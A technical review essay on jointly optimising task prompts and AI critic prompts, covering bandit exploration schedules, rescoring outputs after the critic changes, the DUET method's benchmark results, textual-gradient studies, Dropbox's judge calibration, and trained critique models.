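If β rises too slowly, the rule keeps using worse arms long after there are enough ratings to identify them. When two prompts' losses differ by 0.3, the rule with β = 1 sends 43 per cent of letters to the worse one, however many ratings the program has collected. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that β must grow at least in proportion to ln(tΔ²)/Δ, where t is the number of uses so far and Δ is the gap between the two arms. For a gap of 0.3 after 100 uses, this expression is about 7. The proof concerns long runs, so 7 is only a rough guide, but it is well above the β of 1 reached in the rare-letters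 test.

If β rises too fast, one unlucky result can rule out the best arm for good. In the paper's example, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and a better arm gives either 1 or 0, with 1 slightly more likely. If the better arm gives 0 on its first pull and β is above 2 ln t from the beginning, there is a real chance that the rule never tries that arm again, and regret then grows with every pull. For gaps smaller than 0.5, β must eventually grow faster than this limit. A schedule that holds β low for a while and then raises it sharply can avoid both problems, but setting it requires knowing the gap and the total number of uses in advance.

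The underlying weakness is that the rule ignores how uncertain each prompt's average loss is. A prompt with a loss of 0.8 on one letter gets the same probability as a prompt that has averaged 0.8 over 100 letters, although the first may just have been tested on a hard letter. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues add random noise to each arm's average and pick the arm with the best result. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pulls, so it is ten times as large for the prompt with one rating as for the one with 100. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) keeps the original rule but alternates it with periods of pure exploration, which also gives much better guarantees.

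Losing one good prompt matters less in CommentNEPA if good prompts are common, because the prompt writer can produce another. In *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, Carpentier and Valko (2015) analyse this condition, assuming that the share of arms (here, prompts) within ε of the best possible arm is roughly ε raised to some power b. About one prompt in ten is within 0.1 of the best if b is 1, but only one in a thousand if b is 3.

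An unlimited supply also creates a trade-off between trying more prompts and measuring each one well. Carpentier and Valko show that when b is below 2, the gap between the chosen arm and the best possible arm can shrink in proportion to 1/√n after n pulls, so halving the gap takes four times as many pulls. When b is 3, it takes about eight times as many. These results concern the quality of the final choice; keeping total regret low requires trying fewer arms. Raab and colleagues cite this work and acknowledge that they know little about how their own prompts' losses are distributed. Their exploration option uses the same formula whatever the value of b, so it probably tries too few prompts when good ones are rare.

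Before launch, a developer could estimate the distribution of prompt quality by generating 50 prompts, running each on the same 20 letters and having the critic rate the summaries. This would take 1,000 summaries and 1,000 critiques, but no expert time. A short search would be enough if several prompts were rated nearly as high as the best, but if one was rated far above the rest, it would be worth generating more prompts.

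### Losses from a critic that has since changed

Everything so far assumes that a prompt's expected loss stays the same. In concurrent optimisation, this loss changes whenever the critic does, so the stored losses reflect the standards of several critics.

Suppose task prompt A has ten ratings from an old critic, each with a loss of 0.2. An expert's corrections lead the program to a new critic, which would give A's summaries 0.4 and those of prompt B 0.35. B is now the better prompt, but A's average still includes the ten old losses. After k new ratings, it is

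(10 × 0.2 + k × 0.4) / (10 + k)

This stays below 0.35 until A has had 30 further trials. The wait grows with the number of old ratings. If A had 1,000 of them, it would take 3,000 more, which exceeds the 1,616 letters in CommentNEPA's four case studies combined. A more successful prompt therefore takes longer to replace after the standard changes, and the expert's correction may reach the critic long before it has much effect on the summaries.

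Bandit researchers have studied changing payouts in other settings. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyses two ways to forget old results. A sliding window averages only the results from the last τ pulls. Discounting keeps every result but multiplies its weight by γ, a factor slightly below 1, with each new pull. If prompt A received every letter after the change, its average would rise above 0.35 after 8 trials with a window of ten and after 11 with a discount factor of 0.9, compared with 30 with no forgetting.

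Forgetting so quickly makes the averages noisy. If losses typically vary by 0.2 from letter to letter, an average of ten has a typical error of about 0.06, which is larger than the difference of 0.05 between A and B. A window of 100 would reduce the error to 0.02 but would respond to the new critic more slowly. Rarely used prompts may also have no ratings left in the window, so the program would have to treat them as untried. Gao and colleagues also use a sliding window in DUET, but to choose training tasks.

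Garivier and Moulines also prove that a method that settles very efficiently on the best arm in a stable setting must do badly when payouts change abruptly. Such a method hardly ever tries the other arms, so it is unlikely to detect that one of them has become the best. This is a reason not to let β rise indefinitely while the critic is still changing.

Other bandit models fit the problem less well. *An Adaptive Approach for Infinitely Many-armed Bandits under Generalized Rotting Constraints* (Kim, Vojnović and Yun, 2024) allows an unlimited number of arms, as CommentNEPA does, but assumes that each arm's reward changes only when that arm is pulled. A new critic changes the losses of all the task prompts, including those not in use.

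### Rating the old outputs again

Concurrent optimisation has two advantages over most changing bandits. The program itself changes the critic, so the time of the change is known. The program also still has the old summaries and can have the new critic rate them. In the example, re-rating them would take ten model calls and immediately raise A's average to 0.4, without any new summaries.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, offers a precedent for rescoring old results when the scorer changes. *PEBBLE* (2021) trained simulated robots with a reward model learned from a trainer's preferences. Each time the reward model changed, the system recalculated the rewards for all stored experience, which made learning more stable and improved performance considerably. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) does the same with a reward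 model learned from a language model's preferences. Rescoring also works when the scorer follows readable instructions. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a tool that rates every record again after each revision of its scoring prompt.

There are good reasons not to save these calls by converting the old scores with a formula, such as adding 0.2 to every old loss. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compares how older and newer versions of three model judges rated the same research proposals. Between 37 and 59 per cent of the proposals in the top 30 per cent changed with the new version. Some of this turnover was random, but it was 12 to 35 percentage points higher than the turnover between repeated ratings by one version. For the two judges that still worked properly, the best straight-line conversion from old to new scores removed less than 8 per cent of the variation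 in how much individual proposals' scores had changed. A formula based on the old score alone also can't separate two proposals that had the same old score but now have different ones.

The third judge, a version of Mistral, gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score, which would make rescoring pointless. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend first testing a new judge on a small set of varied examples, using about 200 calls. If the scores have collapsed, the judge should not be used. If the order has changed, the old outputs need new ratings, and if only the average has moved, a conversion is enough. They changed the model and not the prompt, so their figures may not carry over to CommentNEPA. But rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of the Mistral judge's scores, so prompt changes can have large effects too.

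*Elmes* (2026) describes a similar check in a system that revises a prompt for producing educational questions and answers, along with the criteria for judging them. The system sets aside a few outputs after the first round and rescores them under each later set of criteria. Because the outputs stay the same, a large change in their scores points to a change in the criteria. CommentNEPA could do this with a fixed set of summaries and run the full rescoring only when their ratings changed noticeably.

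When the critic changes, the program could rescore just 30 stored summaries for each task prompt still in regular use, preferably from the same letters, and drop the other old losses from the averages. With ten such prompts, this would take 300 calls. In CommentNEPA, the critic changes gradually because each expert rating alters the probabilities of several critic prompts, so it would make sense to rescore after each batch of reviews rather than after every rating.

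Critic prompts have a different problem. A critic prompt may have achieved its low loss on summaries full of biographical detail, which the current task prompts no longer produce. The expert ratings behind that loss remain valid unless the expert's standard changes, but the loss would be weak evidence of how well the prompt judges the newer, better summaries. Measuring that would require new expert ratings.

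The program can use old expert ratings to test new critic prompts. If the expert has rated 50 summaries, the program can run a new critic prompt on all 50 and compute its squared errors before using it on a live letter. This takes 50 model calls and none of the expert's time, and it removes the long wait for a first loss. It also tests every critic prompt on the same summaries, whereas ordinary bandit feedback depends on which summaries each prompt received.

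### Revising a summary until its rating stops rising

The critic's ratings also control CommentNEPA's self-critique loop, in which the task model revises a summary after each critique and the critic rates the revision. The loop ends when the rating is high enough or stops rising, and the program passes the highest-rated version to the next stage. If three versions got ratings of 6, 8 and 7, the loop would stop after the third and the program would pass on the second. A critic that gives nearly every summary an 8 would end the loop after the second version, whether or not the revision was better.

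The loop's several ratings for each letter are not independent evidence about the task prompts. Suppose a prompt gets an easy letter, whose first summary is rated 9 and needs no revision, and a hard letter, whose four versions are rated 4, 5, 6 and 6. The average loss is 0.44 over all five ratings but 0.28 over the two versions passed on. The first average counts the hard letter four times and the easy one once, so a prompt can look worse only because it received more hard letters.

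Revisions also start from earlier work. If the program picks a new prompt for each version, prompt B might turn prompt A's 6 into an 8 and receive the lower loss, even though the 8 is partly due to A's draft and the critic's advice. Comparing task prompts only on their first drafts would avoid both problems. This would give fewer ratings per letter, but each would be a fairer measure of the prompt. The final version's rating is a poor substitute because it is the highest of several noisy ratings and so tends to be too high.

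Raab and colleagues did not compare CommentNEPA's summaries with and without the loop, so how much it improves them is unknown. Zhang and Yang ran a small test of six rounds of revision on research proposals. Scores rose when the judge rated the first and last versions afresh, but revision guided by the judge did not do detectably better than a generic control. The test used 20 pairs, which may have been too few to detect a modest benefit. A similar comparison in CommentNEPA would be simple, because the database already holds every first draft and the version the program passed on. An expert could rate a few dozen of these pairs without knowing which version came first.

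## Updating both at once, in turn, or one after the other

CommentNEPA has no fixed order of updates, because the expert's and the critic's ratings can arrive at any time. A system that rewrites its task and critic prompts needs a schedule, because each rewrite uses a batch of outputs and ratings produced with the current prompts. It can rewrite both prompts after each batch, rewrite them in alternate rounds, or finish tuning the critic before it starts on the task. Developers who train a model's weights face the same choice.

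DUET alternates, and Gao and colleagues also ran versions of it with the other schedules.

### A critic that suits one task prompt

They write the problem as two nested searches. Let q(x, y) be the true quality of output y for task x, θ the task prompt and φ the critic prompt.

best task prompt: the θ with the highest average q(x, y), for outputs y written under θ

best critic prompt for θ: the φ with the lowest average L(critic's evaluation of y, q(x, y)), for outputs y written under θ

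The loss L covers both the accuracy of the critic's score and the usefulness of its written critique. The second search is nested because the best critic depends on θ. A new task prompt produces different outputs, for which a different critic may be best.

In practice, the choice of task prompt and the critic depend on each other. The critic does not appear in the first line, but nobody can observe q during the search, so the critic's score has to take its place.

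Suppose an expert's corrections have produced a critic prompt that deducts points for biography. Task prompts that leave out the biography are then selected, and soon none of the summaries has one. The critic now rates the summaries about equally, although some misstate the Hawaiian official's request for a definition of "sufficiently avoid". If the developers had tuned the critic first and then frozen it, it would keep rating them this way. If both prompts change after every batch, a rise in the average rating could mean that the summaries improved or that the critic became more lenient. Alternation changes only one prompt at a time, but each prompt gets half as many updates in the same number of rounds.

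### One round of DUET

In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 is both the task agent and the critic. Both prompts start empty, except in one benchmark, where the task agent's prompt needs a few lines about the required format. Each round has the same steps.

DUET first chooses a batch of training tasks, usually eight. It runs every task twice to begin with, then favours the tasks whose scores have recently changed most from one run to the next. Gao and colleagues reason that a task with a steady score is either solved already or still too hard to teach anything. The rule adapts the sliding-window method of Garivier and Moulines:

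priority = average recent change + √(c × ln(w) / n)

Here w is the length of the window in rounds, n is the number of score changes observed for the task within it, and c is 0.01. With a window of ten rounds, a task whose score moved by 0.20 on average over four observations has a priority of 0.28. One that moved by 0.05 in its only observation has a priority of 0.20. A task with no observations in the window goes to the front. The rule can't distinguish a task that responds to new prompts from one that the critic scores erratically, so some of the effort probably goes to tasks whose scores are just noisy.

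The task agent then carries out the batch, and the critic inspects the results. For spreadsheets, the critic can run code on the workbook and look at screenshots. It returns a score and a critique that cites evidence.

DUET revises the critic prompt in odd rounds and the task prompt in even rounds. A separate update agent reads the current prompt, the batch and the revision history, then writes a new version. Its instructions are to treat the critic's report as evidence rather than truth, and to avoid rules that fit only one task.

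DUET limits each revision with an edit budget borrowed from SkillOpt. Every unbroken stretch of changed text counts as one edit, and the budget falls gradually from four edits to two. The first revision of each prompt is exempt because the prompt starts out empty. If a later revision exceeds the budget by more than 15 per cent, the update agent gets one chance to trim it. DUET then rejects the revision only if it still has more than twice the permitted number of edits. A budget of four can therefore let through eight edits, and a single edit can be a whole new section. The final prompts for finance questions are more than a thousand words each. Longer prompts also use more tokens (word fragments). On spreadsheet tasks, usage rose from 26,500 tokens per task to 40,300, though GEPA's prompts needed 46,200.

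Finally, DUET tests both prompts on a small set of labelled validation tasks and saves the best version of each. It stops when neither has improved for ten rounds. Because it saves them separately, the task prompt and critic prompt it returns may never have been used together.

The finance prompts show the two tasks shaping each other. The task prompt tells the agent to list every figure it needs, find each one in a page it has actually opened, and cite only that page. The critic prompt tells the critic to look for the figures in the saved text of those pages. That text evidently had gaps, because the critic prompt distinguishes a weak source from a good source whose text failed to load. An answer whose only fault is the second can still score 7 or 8 out of 10. This is sensible if the retrieval system caused the failure, but a critic could learn to excuse unverified citations in the same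 way, and DUET has no expert who would object.

### Results on four benchmarks

Gao and colleagues tested DUET on four sets of tasks. Finance Agent Benchmark contains financial questions that require web research and citations, and a language model marks the answers on seven dimensions. τ²-Bench simulates customer-service conversations and checks whether the agent did everything required. They also used the 60 GDPval tasks that require an Excel workbook, and measured how often the agent's work beat a human professional's. SpreadsheetBench tasks involve editing existing workbooks, and a task counts as correct only if every checked cell is right.

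The baselines were GEPA and SkillOpt, which improve a task prompt against a fixed critic. Each was run with the untuned critic and, separately, with the benchmark's reference evaluator as the critic. DUET was also run with the reference evaluator in place of its changing critic. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs.

| | Finance Agent | τ²-Bench | GDPval | SpreadsheetBench |
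|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task agent before optimisation | 92.8 ± 0.6 | 80.3 ± 2.1 | 47.6 ± 3.3 | 72.6 ± 0.7 |
| SkillOpt, untuned critic | 94.0 ± 1.4 | 84.7 ± 6.4 | 48.8 ± 4.0 | 81.6 ± 1.1 |
| GEPA, untuned critic | 94.4 ± 1.1 | 83.3 ± 5.8 | 50.7 ± 1.6 | 82.8 ± 1.4 |
| DUET, changing critic | 96.5 ± 0.4 | 89.4 ± 2.5 | 52.2 ± 1.8 | 84.7 ± 0.4 |
| SkillOpt, reference evaluator | 95.7 ± 0.4 | 83.9 ± 2.7 | 47.1 ± 2.4 | 83.4 ± 0.4 |
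| GEPA, reference evaluator | 95.9 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 4.1 | 50.7 ± 2.6 | 83.0 ± 2.0 |
| DUET, reference evaluator | 96.0 ± 0.2 | 86.1 ± 2.7 | 54.9 ± 2.4 | 84.7 ± 1.0 |
| Critic's agreement before | 67.9 ± 1.1 | 88.7 ± 3.1 | 68.4 ± 1.0 | 71.9 ± 1.3 |
| Critic's agreement after DUET | 75.0 ± 2.9 | 89.3 ± 2.3 | 78.5 ± 6.1 | 72.8 ± 1.9 |

DUET with a changing critic beat both baselines with the untuned critic on all four benchmarks. That consistency is some evidence in its favour, but most of the margins are small, and only the one on the finance questions is clear. The spreads overlap on τ²-Bench and GDPval and are barely separate on SpreadsheetBench. On GDPval, the 1.5-point lead over GEPA amounts to less than one of the 49 test tasks.

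Gao and colleagues emphasise more strongly that DUET also beat GEPA and SkillOpt when these used the reference evaluator, and they credit the changing critic. But DUET still beat both baselines on every benchmark when it used the reference evaluator as a fixed critic (the last DUET row for the task agent), so part of its advantage must come from its task selection, its update agent or some other feature that the baselines lack. Within DUET, replacing the reference evaluator with a changing critic raised the score by 0.5 and 3.3 points on two benchmarks, made no difference on SpreadsheetBench, and lowered it by 2.7 points on GDPval. A critic that began with an empty prompt therefore did about as well as an evaluator designed for the purpose. This is useful for a new task with no evaluator, but it isn't evidence that a changing critic beats a good fixed one.

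The critic improved on two benchmarks and hardly at all on the others. Gao and colleagues suggest that the τ²-Bench and SpreadsheetBench pairs, each with one success and one failure, differ only in coarse ways that the untuned critic could already recognise. This may be right for τ²-Bench, where agreement started at 89 per cent, but agreement on SpreadsheetBench started at 72 per cent and could have risen much further.

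The larger gains come from small tests. The gain on the finance questions is between five and six of 78 pairs, and the gain on GDPval is three or four of 34. Each test also targets one weakness. In the finance pairs the worse answer has more citations, and in the GDPval pairs the worse workbook looks fuller. A critic could get better at resisting these cues without getting better at judging ordinary work.

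Some of the GDPval gain may come from fixing the format of the critic's verdicts rather than improving its judgement. The final critic prompt has a long passage about returning the verdict in a form the program can read. Stray tags in earlier verdicts had caused the program to lose scores, and one piece of work that the critic had called excellent got a middling default score instead. The critic prompt for SpreadsheetBench contains a similar warning. In CommentNEPA the API enforces the output format, so this kind of gain would not be available.

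The lack of human judgements matters most for the finance questions, where the reference evaluator is another language model.

To test how much the labelled validation tasks helped, Gao and colleagues ran DUET on GDPval for a fixed 50 rounds and took the last version of each prompt. The task agent scored 53.1 ± 1.4 and the critic 74.0 ± 2.2, close to the original results. That is reassuring, but GDPval had only three validation tasks, so they could not have helped much anyway. There is no such test for SpreadsheetBench, which had 20 validation tasks.

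### How much the schedule contributed

The comparisons between schedules all come from the finance benchmark, along with tests of the other parts of the design.

| Version of DUET | Task agent | Critic's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 92.8 | 67.9 |
| Full version | 96.5 | 75.0 |
| Critic prompt changes, task prompt fixed | 92.8 | 68.8 |
| Both prompts change in every round | 95.4 | 70.1 |
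| Training tasks in rotation | 95.9 | 62.7 |
| Edit budget from eight down to four | 95.7 | 74.2 |
| No edit budget | 95.7 | 67.2 |
| Task selection with c = 0 | 94.8 | 69.5 |
| Task selection with c = 0.1 | 94.9 | 71.2 |

When the task prompt stayed fixed, the critic gained 0.9 points, a smaller change than one test pair would make. Gao and colleagues conclude that a critic needs a changing task agent to keep exposing new weaknesses. The result fits the nested problem, but also a simpler explanation in which the critic had no labels and soon ran out of things to learn from the same kind of answer.

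They also tried the sequential schedule, tuning the critic first and then freezing it while they optimised the task agent. They report that alternation did better, but they show this only in a plot, without the numbers. The comparison was also unfavourable to the sequential schedule, because its first stage is the critic-only version, so the critic they froze was probably hardly better than the untuned one.

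Updating both prompts in every round lowered the task agent's score by 1.1 points and the critic's by 4.9. Gao and colleagues argue that alternating works better because, if only one prompt changes, any change in the score must be due to that prompt. This explanation is only partly convincing. Scores from consecutive rounds do differ by a single update, but with 20 training tasks and batches of eight, a task in rotation comes up every two or three rounds, and by then both prompts have usually changed. Alternation therefore gives a clean comparison only for tasks that appear in consecutive rounds.

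Adaptive task selection makes such repeats more likely, which may partly explain why it mattered so much to the critic. With tasks in rotation, the critic ended at 62.7, below the 67.9 it had with an empty prompt. It declined even though DUET keeps the critic version with the best validation result, so the benchmark's six validation tasks were probably too few to choose a critic reliably. Adaptive selection helped the task agent at only one setting of c. With c at 0 or 0.1, the agent scored about a point lower than with plain rotation.

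The edit budget also affected the task agent and the critic differently. Removing it lowered the task agent's score by 0.8 points, the same as doubling it, but removing it also returned the critic to roughly its starting level.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the task agent improves because the critic does. The version with the worst critic had the second-best task agent. Gao and colleagues ran nine versions of DUET on this benchmark with Claude Opus 4.8 and both prompts changing. Seven are in the table, and the other two used different starting prompts. Across the nine, the correlation between the critic's agreement and the task agent's score is about zero. With GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Claude, gains in one score also did not match gains in the other. On τ²-Bench the task agent rose from 83.3 to 89.6 while the critic fell from 74.1 to 73.6, and on SpreadsheetBench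 the critic rose from 45 to 55 while the task agent gained less than a point.

Nine averages within two points of each other can't rule out a modest link, and agreement on pairs built around citations may be the wrong measure of a critic's usefulness. But the update agent can also draw on the files, the web and its own knowledge of financial research, so it may be able to write a better task prompt even with a mediocre critic.

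The runs with other starting prompts support the same conclusion. One began with a task prompt containing instructions to speculate and leave out sources. DUET deleted those instructions in its first revision, and the agent finished at 95.8. Starting from the benchmark's published prompt, the agent finished at 95.0, below the 96.5 it reached from an empty prompt. The critic's starting prompt made almost no difference to its initial agreement with the reference evaluator. The critic agreed on 68.0 per cent of pairs when instructed to be partial and ignore accuracy, compared with 67.9 per cent with an empty prompt and 68.2 per cent with a standard judging prompt.

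### Wrong feedback that raises the score

Other research gives more reason to doubt that the content of the feedback drives the improvement. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a popular way of using critiques to rewrite prompts. In numerical training, a gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. A "textual gradient" is written advice on how to change a prompt. One model call describes how an answer should change, another describes how the prompt should change to produce that answer, and a third rewrites the prompt.

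They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with unusual operators. Training on wrong answers caused no significant drop in accuracy on any of the three datasets, though it should have ruined the prompts if the advice worked like a gradient. Even 100 rounds of this training did not teach the model to give wrong answers. Asking a model to improve the prompt without any training data raised accuracy on two of the three datasets. They suggest that optimisation mostly adds general advice, such as to reason step by step or to avoid hitting the length limit. Removing the correct answers altogether did lower accuracy on the logic puzzles, so feedback mattered in at least that case. With 30 runs per version, the main tests would probably have caught a large effect but could have missed a small one.

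Melcer and colleagues also optimised a task prompt and a critic prompt at the same time. Their program revised the critic prompt by comparing the critic's verdicts with the correct answers. It improved the task prompt only through the critic. On the science questions and the arithmetic, the results did not differ significantly from those of using the correct answers directly. On the logic puzzles, a critic that gave scores from 0 to 100 did worse if the program adopted every new task prompt automatically.

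The most successful prompt for the puzzles came from a false critique. Each puzzle asks whether each of three people is telling the truth, and occasionally the right answer is "unknown". In one puzzle, the task model answered "unknown" for all three. The critic marked this wrong and asserted that all three told the truth, although one person's status was impossible to determine. The rewriting step turned the critique into an emphatic instruction never to accept "unknown" too early, wrongly claiming that every puzzle has a definite answer. Accuracy still rose, because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often.

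A similar instruction in CommentNEPA might be that every letter contains a request. If the model tended to miss requests, average ratings could well rise, but the model would invent requests for letters that made none. A better score therefore doesn't show that the critic's reasoning was sound. An expert who reads the new prompt may spot the problem sooner than one who reads only summaries.

DUET lacks a control run in which the update agent gets critiques written for other outputs. If the task agent improved just as much in that run, the critic would deserve little of the credit. The older results may not carry over to DUET, since Melcer and colleagues used one model from early 2025 and DUET's update agent can check critiques against the files. But the test would take few resources compared with the experiments Gao and colleagues have already run.

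Checking new prompts before adopting them helps mainly by letting the program choose from several candidates, rather than by keeping out bad ones. Melcer and colleagues compared automatic adoption with generating several candidates and keeping the one that did best on a validation set, but only if it beat the current prompt. On the logic puzzles, generating five candidates per round gave a clear improvement, but generating only one, which the program could still reject, did not.

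### Feedback on a critic with several criteria

Critic prompts can be hard to optimise when the critic rates more than one quality. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) optimised a judge that scored news summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. They had expert ratings for all the summaries and tried ten setups, which differed in how they gave feedback and whether they validated new prompts. In six of the ten, no later prompt beat the original instruction, "Rate from 1 to 5".

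One cause was vague feedback. One model wrote the advice, and another rated how closely it addressed each criterion. The rating was 9.0 out of 10 when the advice covered one criterion at a time, but 3.7 when it covered all four together. The rewriting model followed the advice closely in both cases, so it carried the vagueness into the prompt. Without validation, one version's correlation with the experts fell from 0.283 to 0.184 within seven steps. Validation prevented such declines but could not make up for poor advice.

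A second problem appeared when Darshan and Divekar combined the best instruction they had found for each of the four criteria into one prompt. The average correlation was 0.232, compared with 0.285 for the original generic prompt. They suspect that length was the cause, since the fluency instruction had grown to about 800 words while the relevance instruction had about four. The long instruction may have drawn the model's attention away from the short one.

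The judge was a small model with eight billion parameters, and each version had only three runs, so a stronger critic might cope better. Still, the finding suggests that if CommentNEPA's critic is to rate brevity, completeness and biographical detail separately, it would be safer to give each criterion its own prompt and call. In the same experiment, judges optimised for a single criterion and validated at each step performed best, with an average correlation of 0.305. Separate prompts would require three critic calls per summary instead of one.

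### Calibrating the critic first at Dropbox

Tuning the critic first is more attractive with human labels than it looks in DUET. Dropbox used this order for Dash, a chat agent that answers questions from a company's documents, messages and meetings. Reviewers scored a small set of internal chats on five dimensions, including whether the agent understood the request and chose the right context (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026, *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*). They also wrote down their reasons and assigned codes for faults such as outdated evidence or incomplete coverage.

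The team then used DSPy, an open-source toolkit for optimising prompts, to revise the judges' prompts until the judges' scores came closer to the reviewers'. The optimisers were GEPA and a version of MIPRO. The written reasons helped because they explained why the judges and reviewers disagreed. If a judge kept giving high scores to answers based on old documents, for example, the optimiser could add an instruction about that fault without changing the rest of the prompt.

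In the second stage, GEPA revised the chat agent's prompt. The program replayed past internal chats under each candidate prompt, the calibrated judges scored the new answers, and their scores and reasons guided the next revision. GEPA had now tuned the critic against people, then the task agent against the critic. The second stage produced six candidate prompts in two weeks, compared with five prompt changes by hand in the previous month. The team limited most revisions to small, targeted instructions and checked every prompt's structure and size, much as DUET's edit budget does.

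After launch, incomplete answers fell by 26 per cent and answers that missed a key aspect of the request fell by 13 per cent, with improvement visible within 24 hours. Before launch, the team had compared each candidate with the existing prompt on the same chats and tested the differences for statistical significance. Jumani and Meyerzon do not explain who or what counted the incomplete answers after launch, how many answers the count covered, or how closely the judges matched the reviewers. If the calibrated judges did the counting, the figure partly measures how well the agent learned to satisfy them. The 26 per cent is also a relative change, so it could describe a fall from 20 per cent of answers to about 15, or from 2 per cent to about 1.5. Padding probably didn't cause the gain, because the average response became 9.8 per cent shorter.

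Dropbox calibrated its judges on answers from an agent that wasn't changing. DUET's critic learned almost nothing under that condition, but Dropbox had labels, and a fixed set of answers can teach a critic a good deal if people have marked where its judgements are wrong. DUET's critic had only its own reports and the files to learn from, so new kinds of output may have been its main source of new information. Its poor result when tuned alone is therefore no reason for a team with expert ratings to avoid starting with the critic.

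Starting there doesn't determine the later steps, because labels on the old prompt's answers are weak evidence of how well the judges rate the new prompt's answers, as with CommentNEPA's critic prompts.

### Retuning one prompt at every step of the other

A more thorough schedule would search for the best inner prompt again each time the outer prompt changes, as the nested problem strictly requires. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2026) does this for judges of AI-generated images. Both of its prompts serve the judge, but the same schedule could apply to a task and its critic.

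To improve the judge's prompt, an optimiser model has to examine images the judge scored wrongly, but models do poorly with more than five or ten images at once. Pan and colleagues therefore had a model describe each image in text. A generic description leaves out details that matter for judging, such as a small flaw in an otherwise convincing picture, so they optimised the description prompt as well.

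Before each revision of the judge's prompt, the system tries several description prompts. It makes a trial revision using the descriptions each one produces, and measures how much the judge's errors on the batch fall. It keeps the description prompt that reduces errors the most, then makes the actual revision. About five description prompts per round and five rounds of revision were enough.

With a fixed request to describe the image in detail, one judge scored 0.73 at identifying unsafe images (1 is perfect). With description prompts chosen in this way, it scored 0.81. Scores on three other datasets rose by 0.04 to 0.09. Much of the benefit did not require a search. When Pan and colleagues only showed the describing model the judge's current prompt, the score for unsafe images rose to 0.78, and the score on another dataset rose by 0.07, compared with 0.09 with the search.

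The equivalent shortcut in CommentNEPA would be to show the critic the current task prompt, which describes the kind of summary to expect. This would take no extra work, but it carries a risk that image descriptions don't. If the task prompt included an instruction to give the correspondent's background, the critic might treat a biography as correct because the summary had followed instructions.

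The full nested search is practical for image judges because people have already labelled every image, and those labels stay valid when the descriptions change. In CommentNEPA, each new task prompt produces new summaries that the expert has not rated, so retuning the critic after every change would require the expert to rate a new set each time. At five minutes per rating, ten ratings after each of 20 changes would take almost 17 hours.

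## Joint training of model weights on the task and the critique

When only prompts change, one model can do both the task and the critique without conflict, because each has its own instructions and the weights stay the same. But if developers train the weights, an update that makes the model a harsher critic may also change how it writes, so they have to decide whether the two tasks should share one set of weights or use separate sets.

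### One model that answers, critiques and revises

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to both perform a task and critique the results, using the same weights for both. The task was to answer a question about a story or article with a short summary. They first fine-tuned a model, meaning they continued its training, on summaries written by people. People then wrote critiques and improved versions of that model's summaries, and the researchers fine-tuned a new model on all the examples collected so far. In the last round, people marked which of the model's critiques were valid.

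The final model could answer a question, estimate whether an answer had a flaw, describe the flaw, estimate whether a critique was valid, and revise an answer with or without a critique. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, and the revision named the game, Minecraft.

Saunders and colleagues shared the weights so that the critic could detect any mistake the writer could recognise, and the results partly support this. As models got larger, the flaws in their summaries became harder to find, but their ability to find those flaws improved faster. When people checked summaries that other people had written to mislead, they found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time with the model's critiques and 27 per cent without them.

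The critiques were less useful for the model's own revisions. They helped only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it estimated to be most helpful. Writing several revisions without a critique and choosing the best seemed to work at least as well.

### Flaws a model can detect but not describe

Sharing weights doesn't ensure that knowledge available in one task shows up in the other. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues had the model write two answers to each question and compared two ways of choosing between them. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw. The second used the model's written critiques, with people judging whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was.

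Choosing summaries by the estimate gave better results than choosing them by the critiques, by about the same margin for small and large models. The model apparently had information about bad summaries that it left out of its critiques. People checked the critiques, which should have helped the second method, so the true difference may be larger. However, some of the information may not have been about the summary's content. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a careless contributor's writing style and mark the answer down without finding an error.

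They repeated the comparison on tasks where a program could check both the answer and the critique. Picking by the estimate also did better on a logic puzzle, but picking by the critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. A result about critiques in one task is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both tasks have correct answers.

The same gap could open in CommentNEPA between the critic's rating and its explanation.

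### A small critic for a model nobody can retrain

In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) argued for separate weights. Their task model was GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and which they could use only through an API. Their critic had 770 million weights, making it more than 200 times smaller.

They give three reasons for keeping the critic separate from the task model. A separate critic works with a task model that is already in use or that only its developer can train. Training the critic doesn't change the task model's general abilities. And teams that can't afford to train the large model can still afford to train a small critic.

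The critic first learned to imitate written critiques, then trained by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, it wrote a critique of GPT-3's answer, GPT-3 revised the answer, and the critic's reward was the similarity of the revision to a reference answer. For summaries and household plans, similarity was the average of three measures of shared words and phrases. Only the critic's weights changed, so this is the reverse of optimising a task model against a fixed critic.

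The second stage, reinforcement, mattered most when the task was to sort lists of words into alphabetical order. GPT-3 alone got 63.7 per cent of lists exactly right. With critiques from the imitation stage, this fell to 38.9 per cent. The examples for that stage came from lists scrambled by a program, and GPT-3 makes different mistakes. After reinforcement, the figure was 66.1 per cent. This is good evidence that a critic has to learn from the errors its own task model makes.

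The results are weaker evidence that the critic was worth training. A fixed instruction to "Improve the answer" achieved 65.9 per cent without a critic, though the trained critic did better when GPT-3 revised the same list several times. On summaries, measured by single-word overlap, the trained critic scored 55.1, the fixed instruction 54.3 and human critiques 58.3. Household plans showed a clearer gain, from 15.8 to 22.1, but this was still well below the 40.7 reached with human critiques.

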